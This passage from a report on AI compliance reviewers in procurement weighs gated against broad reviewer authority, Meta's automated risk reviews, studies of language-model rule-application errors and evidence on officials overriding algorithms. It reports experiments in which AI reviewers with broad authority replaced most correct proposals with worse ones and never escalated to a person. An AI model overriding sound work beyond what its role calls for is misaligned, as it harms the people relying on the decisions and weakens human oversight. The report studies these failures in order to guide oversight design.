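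A proposal can be in one of three states. It is correct (C) if it is the best permitted option, in violation (V) if it breaks the constraint, and compliant but suboptimal (U) if it satisfies the constraint but a better permitted option exists. For each state, δ is the percentage of cases that end with the best option under the gate, minus the percentage under broad authority. The overall effect weights each δ by π, the share of proposals in that state:

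Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

A positive Δ favours the gate. Ali tested every task in all three states with two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The values of δ, in percentage points, were:

| Tasks and model | Correct | Violation | Compliant but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
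| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad authority, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals by replacing the best option with a worse one. The gate spoiled none, which follows from its rule because an accurate record cannot show a breach in a correct proposal. The figure of 85, however, is an observed result of how the models behaved. The gate also kept almost all of the repairs to violations.

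The gate's drawback is that the reviewer can't change proposals that are compliant but suboptimal. This mattered little on spatial tasks, because broad review found the best option in only two of 96 such cases for Qwen and six for Mistral. The models were much better at improving portfolios, so the gate lowered performance on those tasks by 51.0 points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

The better rule therefore depends on the mix of proposals. Suppose that 80% of portfolio proposals are correct, 10% violate the constraint and 10% are suboptimal. For Mistral, the gate gains 0.8 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 87.5, or about 23.7 points. If only 20% are correct and 70% are suboptimal, it loses about 53.1 points. Ali calculates that when no proposal violates the constraint, the gate does better on portfolios once more than 46.2% of proposals are correct for Qwen, or 68.3% for Mistral.

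An organisation that cares mainly about breaches has a stronger reason to use the gate. When the three states were equally common, the gate raised compliance on portfolio tasks by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral, because broad review sometimes replaced a permitted option with a forbidden one.

The form always requested a recommendation, which may have pushed the reviewers to change proposals. Ali therefore reran 48 spatial tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen now kept every correct proposal, but it left 19 of 48 violations in place and improved none of the suboptimal proposals. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases, so an office can't assume that an "escalate" option will bring difficult cases to a person.

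Ali also had the models write their own spatial proposals, most of which were compliant but suboptimal. Compared with no review, broad review by Qwen corrected two choices and spoiled seven, while gated review corrected one and spoiled none. Broad review by Mistral corrected six and spoiled four, while gated review left all ten of those choices unchanged. Broad review was therefore slightly better with Mistral, even though Mistral often made choices worse.

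The models were small and compressed, and the tasks were synthetic tables with a known right answer, which real contracts rarely have. The reviewer was also overruling another AI, not a human official, who could respond to a bad finding by opening the file, arguing or ignoring it. Ali tested none of those responses. The figure of 85 out of 96 is therefore not an estimate of how often a procurement reviewer would spoil a sound contract.

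A gate, like a compliance contract, is only as good as the constraint someone writes into it. A gate that checked only for matching words would let ALICE's false certificate alerts through.

If flags are advisory, an office could use the gate to decide how much force each one has and still let the official override it. A flag with a checkable record would put the contract on hold, and a flag without one would appear as a note. Ali suggests, but does not test, a related arrangement in which the reviewer has authority over verifiable violations and sends other changes to a person or a further check.

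### Meta's instant decisions

Until 2025, Meta required human risk assessors to approve new features before they reached billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team must verify that it has met the requirements before launch, so the decision is in effect a hold that the team can release by confirming its own compliance. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default.

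"AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," the company's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Sherman, people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, software applies them, and issues that the automated review flags or the rules do not cover go to a person. Meta also told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel cases. Protti says the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

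Critics doubt that product teams will use their new discretion well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The internal documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. This seems inconsistent with the "low-risk" description, although some decisions in those areas may be routine.

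Much of this disagreement is about where humans should exercise control. Sherman thinks they should do so by writing the rules, whereas the critics want someone outside the product team to look at each significant change. The accounts conflict more directly over who sends a project to human review. Allyn and Bond report that the product team decides, while Sherman says that flagged issues and issues the rules don't cover go to people. In either case, if a team answers the questionnaire wrongly or the rules omit a risk, no flag appears and the product can launch without outside review. Only an audit of unflagged projects would find the mistake. Protti describes the new reviews as faster and more accurate but gives no error rates.

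Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* reported that in October 2025 Meta told staff in its risk division that it was eliminating roles because of advances in automation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 people. Meta's assurances depend on having enough experts left to take the difficult cases and audit the rest, though the cuts do not show that reviews got worse.

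## Deciding whether to override a particular flag

A flag's force determines what happens while the flag is open, but the official with the laptop contract still has to decide whether to sign it. A sensible procedure is to restate the alleged breach, check the facts and whether the rule applies, consider what information the reviewer lacked, and weigh the two possible errors, which are overriding a correct flag and following a mistaken one. Many flags won't need every step. If the reviewer misread the price, the official can correct the figure and run the check again.

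### Checking the flag against the file

The official restates the breach in one sentence that gives the rule, the fact and the conflict between them. For the laptops, it might be "The unit price is above our limit for comparable machines, judging by these five past purchases." The official then knows what to look up.

Some flags contain no finding to accept or override. ProPublica found that the Veterans Affairs tool had marked every field of one contract "not found" and still classed it as suitable for cancellation. The contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. In such cases, someone should rerun the review on the complete file.

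The official should check the facts behind a flag at their source. The Veterans Affairs tool extracted contract values from the documents, even though a public database held accurate ones. It sometimes picked up an outdated value or an unrelated number. It also read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The official therefore needs to know which documents the AI reviewer read and how much of each.

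These checks are often quick. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) assessed about 7,000 automated checks of individual fields in 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no manual validation because the result was either correct or contained an obvious error, such as a misplaced digit. Somebody still has to read the results to notice such errors.

A reviewer can also get the facts right and apply the wrong rule. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on Chinese civil cases decided after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The older law still governed some disputes because the events had happened before the change. In their reasoning modes, all nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. They could tell which statute a provision came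 from at least 88% of the time, so the errors weren't due to ignorance of the law. A mild hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. Newer models may do better, but if the office changed its price limit in March and the laptop order dates from February, the official should still check which limit the reviewer used.

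Exceptions cause similar trouble. In one test case in *RuleWeaver* (2026), unpaid fees accrued interest unless an exception applied. The model identified the relevant premise but reversed the exception, so it concluded that no interest was due. *LAVA* (2026), on auditing financial documents, puts complex or exception-driven scenarios at about 10% to 25% of document–rule pairs. The official should read the rule itself, including its exceptions and the date it took effect.

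A flag may quote the right rule even if the verdict doesn't depend on it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models compliance cases and then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or reversed its obligations. On average, each model changed its verdict less than 10% of the time. Four of the models still judged about 90% to 92% of the original cases correctly, mostly because the facts alone settled them. When deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the models had been following the rule closely. These were older open models, so the exact rates may not hold for a current reviewer. The risk is probably greatest when an ordinary-looking contract falls under an unusual rule.

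Finally, the official should consider information that never reached the reviewer. The urgency of the laptop order may appear only in an email, and an approval may exist only in another department's system. The buyer usually knows about these things but also wants the contract signed, so the official should ask for evidence that can be checked, such as the dated message reporting that the old laptops had failed. It's also worth asking about facts that would count against the contract, such as whether the buyer split a large purchase into several small ones to stay under a limit, which a reviewer that reads one order at a time cannot detect.

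### Running the check again

An official in doubt may want to run the check again, since doing so takes little effort. The result is most informative when it changes. If the reviewer flags the same file in three runs out of five, chance is affecting the verdict and the flag deserves less weight.

Even strong models vary in this way. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a group. These rates don't carry over directly to contract review, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters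 less for text than for scanned pages. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months. Still, the gap shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will handle a slightly different version of the same question.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers doesn't show that they are right, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 exam papers twice, a week apart, and no paper crossed a grade boundary. The study treats this as good repeatability, which it distinguishes from accuracy, meaning agreement with a reference standard.

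*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test of nested exceptions ("required unless B applies, unless C overrides B"). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 scenarios correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues reran each of the seven failures ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed, so an official who reruns a check a month later may be using a different model without knowing it. Simpson and colleagues sell a rival rule engine, so they have an interest in finding such failures, but they have published their scenarios and test code.

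Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. On one multiple-choice test, when the larger model got the same question wrong twice, its two answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 59% without. Reasoning was still worth having because it made errors rarer. The medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated.

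When the only possible verdicts are "breach" and "no breach", any two wrong verdicts on the same case will match, so the official will learn more by comparing the reasons from different runs. If five runs all report a breach but cite different facts, the official needs to check each fact separately.

Rewording the question can reveal that a flag depends on how the question was phrased, but it can also replace one kind of error with another. When Simpson and colleagues told the model more explicitly how to handle exemptions, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the new prompt also introduced 20 wrongful approvals.

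A reviewer's verdict can also depend on whether it considers one rule or the whole rulebook. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether AI responses broke a set of rules, first one rule at a time and then all together. The overall verdict differed from the one implied by the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57. The models were nearly always more lenient with the full set. In one scenario, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach of the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but no breach when given the whole set.

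Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare these verdicts with, so the lenient ones may sometimes have been right. A flag that an official sees in a single-rule check may disappear in a full-rulebook check of the same contract. Making the model go through the rules one by one before its overall verdict did not reliably fix this, as it reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two.

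The best second run changes one thing the official has reason to suspect. For the laptops, that means replacing the comparison machines with the correct model. If the flag disappears, the official knows it depended on the comparison. Rerunning an unchanged check until it passes is a bad idea. The hypothetical reviewer misses 10 of every 100 breaches. If those misses were random and independent, five reruns would produce at least one clean result for about 41% of real breaches (1 − 0.9⁵).

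A colleague's opinion may be no more consistent than a second run of the AI reviewer. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 human graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they re-marked work they had already graded. A new document, such as the laptops' specification sheet, is usually more useful for deciding about the flag than another reading of the same file.

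### Weighing the two possible errors

After these checks the official may still be unsure. The comparison that set the default for unread flags also works for a single one, if *p* is now the probability that this particular contract breaks a rule. With *B* still the cost of passing a bad contract and *D* the cost of stopping a sound one, the official should override when

*p* < *D* / (*B* + *D*)

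Suppose that stopping a sound contract costs 10,000 and passing a bad one costs 50,000, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. In the hypothetical office, 90 of the 280 flags (32%) are right. This is above the threshold, so an average flag should stand even though it is probably wrong. Overriding all 280 flags would pass 90 bad contracts at a cost of 4.5 million, while letting them all stand would stop 190 sound contracts at a cost of 1.9 million.

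The official can do better than either policy by finding evidence about the individual contract. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is how many times more likely the evidence is to turn up if the contract is sound than if it breaks a rule. Multiplying the existing odds by this ratio gives the new odds. An average flagged contract has odds of 190 to 90 of being sound, or about 2.1 to 1, and the threshold of 17% corresponds to odds of 5 to 1. To justify an override, the evidence must therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

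Suppose the official discovers that the reviewer compared the laptops with a cheaper model, and past files show this mistake in 40% of wrong price flags but only 10% of right ones. Some right flags contain the mistake because a contract can be overpriced even by the correct comparison. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds of a sound contract rise to about 8.4 to 1 and the probability of a breach falls to about 11%, which is low enough to override the flag. If there is time, it would be better to redo the comparison with the right model, which might settle the question. On these figures, a check that was certain to resolve an average flag would be worth up to about 6,800, the expected cost of letting the flag stand.

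The answer depends heavily on the costs and on the base rate, the share of all contracts that break a rule. Throughout the table, the reviewer flags 90% of bad contracts and 10% of sound ones. The last three columns give the likelihood ratio that would justify an override.

| Contracts that break a rule | Flags that are right | Breach costs 2 times a needless stop | Breach costs 5 times a needless stop | Breach costs 20 times a needless stop |
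|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | No further evidence | No further evidence | 1.8 |
| 5% | 32% | No further evidence | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 69% | 4.5 | 11.3 | 45 |

Where the table shows "no further evidence", an average flag does not justify a stop. The office should reduce that flag's force rather than make officials override it every time.

The share of flags that are right can fall after launch. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to select Housing Benefit claims for review. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two in three of the high-risk cases reviewed in the pilot involved a wrong payment, but only one in three did after three years of use. Big Brother Watch campaigns against this kind of profiling, but the figures came from the department. If an office with the 5-to-1 costs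 saw the same decline, the likelihood ratio needed for an override would drop from 10 to 2.5, and an official still relying on the pilot figure would let too many wrong flags stand.

An office can estimate what share of its own flags are right by fully investigating a random sample of them, including ones that officials accepted. A small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If 16 out of 50 flags turn out to be right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 46%, and the likelihood ratio needed anywhere from 1.3 to 4.3.

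The losses are harder to estimate than the probabilities. *D* should include the supplier's loss as well as the office's, and a two-day delay causes a much smaller loss than a refusal. *LAVA* lists costly investigations, delays and loss of trust among the effects of false flags, and loss of trust is hard to put a figure on. Officials can't do this arithmetic for every contract, but the office can work out a threshold for each rule in advance and tell them roughly how strong the evidence must be. Whether officials then override the right flags has to be tested separately.

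### Which reasons count

A reason for overriding is sound if it makes a breach less likely or shows that the rules permit what the contract does.

| Reason | Sound? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Yes | The alleged breach depends on something untrue |
| Wrong rule | Yes | The rule does not cover this contract, or did not at the relevant date |
| Authorised exception | Yes | The rules allow this departure, and the contract meets the conditions |
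| Relevant information outside the file | Yes, if someone can check it | The reviewer reached its verdict without it |
| The deadline is close | No | Bad contracts have deadlines too |
| The proposer is senior | No | Rank is not evidence about the contract |
| The tool is often wrong | No | The share of flags that are right already includes its errors |

The last reason counts the same evidence twice. About two in three flags in the hypothetical office are wrong, and the official already started from that figure. This reason is probably the most tempting because it is true. An official who thinks the tool has become worse should ask the office to measure it again.

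Deadlines need more care, because delay can do harm. If stopping the laptop contract would cost 40,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would rise to about 44% and an average flag would no longer justify a stop. But a buyer could claim that any contract is urgent. An office should therefore define urgency in its rules, as the hypothetical one does, and have someone other than the buyer confirm that the order meets the definition, so that the deadline becomes part of an authorised exception.

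Time pressure can also make people accept bad flags. A 2025 executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the engineer behind the Veterans Affairs tool told ProPublica that there were 90,000. Even before he built the tool, staff sometimes had little time to defend contracts that DOGE wanted to cancel. One recalled having only a few hours, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, and an internal email limited responses to 255 characters, which is barely enough to identify an error and too few to explain the evidence. If nobody had time to answer a flag, the lack of an objection is not evidence that the flag was right.

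A manager's seniority is not a reason to override a flag on a contract they proposed. If the manager knows something relevant, the official should record and check it like any other information. A manager with the power to grant an exception can also use that power openly.

### When the rule itself is bad

Suppose the official corrects the comparison and the laptops are still over the price limit. The order turns out not to be urgent, but the limit is three years old and no supplier now sells a suitable laptop below it. The flag is correct because the contract breaks the rule.

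A quiet override would get the laptops delivered but leave the limit in place for the next buyer, whose official might be stricter. Suppliers who did not bid because of the limit would never learn that the office was willing to ignore it. If an authorised exception applies, the official should use it. If not, the official should ask the body that owns the rule to change it.

The opposing view is that officials need discretion, because nobody can write rules that foresee every case. The Veterans Affairs review gives this view some support. Its instructions listed jobs that department staff could supposedly take over from contractors, and the tool flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. Cary Coglianese, who studies government use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that judging whether staff could do the work requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care,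 management and staffing, and warned that moving some of it in-house could draw staff away from patients. An official who followed the instructions faithfully could therefore have harmed the patient care that the review was meant to protect.

The cost calculation has the same flaw because it assumes that stopping a contract that breaks a rule does no harm, even when the rule is bad. An official who waits months for a new price limit may leave staff without working computers.

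This is a good argument for allowing discretion, but officials should not use it quietly. An office can write a general exception for cases in which applying a rule would clearly defeat its purpose, and decide who may grant it. The official then grants it openly, records the reason and notifies the body responsible for the rule. If a case arises before such an exception exists and waiting would cause serious, immediate harm, an open override may still be the least bad choice, though the official should expect to defend it. Waiting is unlikely to cause that much harm in the case of the old laptop prices, so the official should hold the contract and ask for a new limit.

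## What happens when officials override algorithms

Researchers have studied officials who depart from algorithmic recommendations in courts, job centres and child-protection agencies. Most of the algorithms produce risk scores, which estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, stay unemployed or come to harm. Most of the studies count any departure as an override, whether or not the recommendation was wrong. In some settings officials made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm, and in others they seem to have caught its mistakes.

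### Bail judges and Swedish caseworkers

US bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

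A judge may override because they want to release more people in general, which is a difference of policy and says nothing about skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, the comparison was with the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. The measure for each judge is

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

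where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A positive Δ means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and the judge had jailed some of the algorithm's 80. But the court's rota assigned judges almost at random, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could see from their cases how such defendants behave, and they extrapolated from the pattern across judges. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

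Only 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar-looking defendants, and had similar years of experience. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the worse judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked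 in law enforcement.

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applied the same method to 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service in 2022. An algorithm predicted each person's chance of finding work within six months and recommended either an independent job search or a support programme, but caseworkers made the final choice. The employment rate among people the caseworkers left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than among those the algorithm would have left to do so, which suggests that the caseworkers were worse at spotting who needed help. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

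Caseworkers may have had other aims, such as giving places to the people who would benefit most, who are not always those at greatest risk. They also had to consider what the jobseeker wanted. Rambjer found some support for this explanation. When caseworkers wrote that they were overriding because someone had good job prospects, their choices were better than random, so poor prediction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But their deviations also lowered employment overall, so they weren't trading accuracy about need for higher employment. They sent more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes, which offset the algorithm's tilt towards immigrants. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

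Private employers may have the same problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence for leaving officials some discretion comes from a software fault. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline gives its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. After launching the tool in August 2016, the county found that some database queries had returned zeros where a family had a record, so workers had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did in 10,946 reports.

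The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After its launch, they investigated 77% of the highest-risk cases, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. When the score on the screen was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 1.7 times the odds for comparable cases with a correct score. Those investigations also led to services or a reopened case more often, which suggests that the workers were right to investigate.

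However, the fault did not affect families at random. Those with long records were probably more exposed to it, and their cases may have looked worse to anyone who took the call. So although Fogliato and colleagues can show that workers used information other than the score, they can't show that workers noticed the score was wrong. The county's data system still had the correct records, which may have helped, but the study could not test this.

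The results were less encouraging where overriding needed a supervisor. If a child's predicted risk score for removal from home reached 18, the software displayed a flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. In 41 cases, a fault made this flag appear by mistake. Workers investigated these cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. The approval rule may therefore have discouraged the overrides an office most wants, those that correct errors. The evidence is weak because there were only 41 cases and the difference in investigation rates was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. The flag also came with a high score, so the score alone might explain some of the effect. When the fault hid a flag that should have appeared, workers investigated at about the same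 high rate as when the flag was visible.

Fogliato and colleagues report that Bushway and colleagues (2012) found a different asymmetry in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some sentencing recommendations. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Officials may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other.

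### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

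Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, though this estimate is only marginally significant (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The teams achieved this without investigating more families or shifting investigations towards children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate were safer than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had chosen better on some basis other than high scores.

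The meeting notes suggest how the score helped. When teams had it, they were more likely to mention siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised years of records, which may have left teams more time to think about the current allegation. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes.

The trial randomised access to the score, and every team kept the power to ignore it. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened without that power by using the control group to simulate a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that children whom the teams investigated but the rule would have skipped would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, the teams with the tool did slightly better on child harm than the simulated rule under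 realistic assumptions. The trial is good evidence that the score helped staff, but it is weaker evidence that staff improved on the score, because their advantage over the rule was not statistically significant.

### How caseworkers talk about a score

Outcome data can't show why people depart from a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. Some of the teams could see the score.

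Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that confirmed the team's decision. Staff mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale; one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old records or alcohol, or lacked information about a recent divorce.

Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did not use the current report. Others were guesses by people who admitted they hadn't read the training material. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a report that lacked important information, but a score of 16 led a member to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts.

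In Douglas County, teams looked up the score after they had discussed the case and reached a view, and it rarely changed their decision. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams looked it up before deliberating, and it changed the discussion. The timing may be one reason for the different results, although the two studies also differ in many other ways.

Officials can also act on a prediction in a way that its designers did not want. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report an experiment from 2013–14 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers. For a random half of each caseworker's clients, an algorithm predicted how long each would be unemployed. The employment service wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to schedule an early second meeting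 with clients predicted to find work within 90 days.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. If someone with a good forecast stays unemployed, a supervisor can blame the caseworker, whereas a bad forecast gives the caseworker an excuse. Caseworkers in the control group did not favour the clients they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that they prefer easy cases. But the experiment varied only what caseworkers saw, not what supervisors could see, so the motive remains an inference.

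### Why the results differ

Whether an override improves on the algorithm depends partly on what the official knows that the algorithm doesn't. In both child-welfare systems, the score left out the current allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case. Staff in the Colorado trial had been trained to understand this, so they knew where their own judgement was needed. The bail judges also had extra information, but much of it was of little use for predicting misconduct, and most of the judges used it badly. To improve on the algorithm, an official therefore needs to have relevant information that it lacks and to recognise that the information is relevant.

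Officials do better than some weak algorithms and worse than others. Sweden's algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the caseworkers still did worse than the algorithm. In Fribourg, the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%, so caseworkers there would have had good reason to ignore it. But an official who knows that a tool is weak on average can't tell from that which of its recommendations are wrong.

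Whether officials decide alone or as a group also matters. The bail judges decided alone, usually from a short report, while the Colorado teams had to agree unanimously. Grimon and Mills suggest that group discussion contributed to their result, but they had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams.

Finally, the studies define a good decision differently, and most can observe the result for only some of the people affected. Bail researchers see misconduct only among released defendants, and Fogliato and colleagues see whether a family needed services only if the county investigated. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

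*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, shows how an outcome can be misleading. It examined 8,352 cases in which the parolee's risk score was close to a boundary between supervision levels. Officers departed from the algorithm's recommended level in about a quarter of them. When they chose stricter supervision, fewer parolees were rearrested within three years. When they chose lighter supervision, the study found no significant effect.

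This may reflect the extra supervision that comes with a stricter override rather than the officers' judgement, since more supervision might reduce arrests no matter whom the officer picked. Angelova and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem by holding the release rate fixed. A fair test in Georgia would compare officers with the algorithm at the same total amount of supervision. The lighter overrides are perhaps more interesting, because they may have saved officers' time without increasing arrests, though the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was no increase.

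### From risk scores to governance reviewers

None of these officials used a language model that checks proposals against rules, which affects what an office can learn from their experience.

A risk score is a forecast, so a judge can't check whether it is right. A governance reviewer's flag concerns a document that already exists, so an official who doubts the laptop flag can often settle the matter by comparing the specifications. Officials with time to check should therefore be able to override flags more accurately than judges override risk scores. It should also be easier to find out afterwards who was right, because whether a contract broke the rule doesn't depend on whether the office signed it. That advantage shrinks when the rule is vague, such as a requirement that a contract "directly supports patient care".

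The bail study also differs from procurement review in the alternative to human judgement. Letting the algorithm decide bail was a serious option because its scores predicted misconduct reasonably well. At Brazil's Ministry of Defence, the control office judged 28 of 29 ALICE alerts unfounded, so letting every alert stand would have been absurd. A high override rate there is a sign that officials are doing their job. The bail result is a warning about how people use discretion, but the 90% figure does not show how many procurement officials would do worse than their AI reviewer.

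Some of this behaviour probably carries over to AI governance review. When a flag confirms their suspicions, officials are likely to accept it without checking, as the Douglas County teams did with scores. They may also focus on the flags that would embarrass them most in front of a supervisor. The Allegheny fault resembles the Veterans Affairs tool's misreading of contract values, and in both cases it makes sense to give staff the original records so they have a chance to notice bad inputs.

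Other effects are harder to predict. The Colorado tool used a fixed set of inputs, and staff knew that it covered only past records. A language model's mistakes have no such clear limits, so officials will find it harder to learn when to distrust it. The Douglas County teams could dismiss a bare number by guessing at its causes, but a language model also gives reasons, and a fluent paragraph that cites a clause may be harder to dismiss, even when it is wrong. Experiments on explanations address this more directly than the field studies do, but they belong with the question of what to show decision-makers.

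### Accuracy against authority

If most bail judges make decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, the argument for stopping them is straightforward. The same number of defendants would go free, and fewer would miss court or be arrested again. Angelova and colleagues say that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct. Bad overrides harm future victims, and also low-risk defendants who are jailed because a judge has just heard about somebody else's crime.

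The argument can also apply to a procurement office. The earlier hypothetical month had 190 wrong flags and 90 right ones, and the costs are still 10,000 for a needless stop and 50,000 for a breach. The table shows the total cost of these errors for officials of varying skill.

| Wrong flags overridden | Right flags overridden | Monthly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.90 million |
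| 50% | 50% | 3.20 million |
| 60% | 30% | 2.11 million |
| 60% | 20% | 1.66 million |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 million |

Officials who override 60% of wrong flags and 30% of right ones do better than chance, but the office would still save money by taking away their power to override. Their discretion saves money only if they override wrong flags at more than about 2.4 times the rate of right ones. If a breach cost only twice as much as a needless stop, even random overrides would do no harm. The accuracy argument therefore depends on the relative costs of breaches and needless stops as well as on the officials' judgment.

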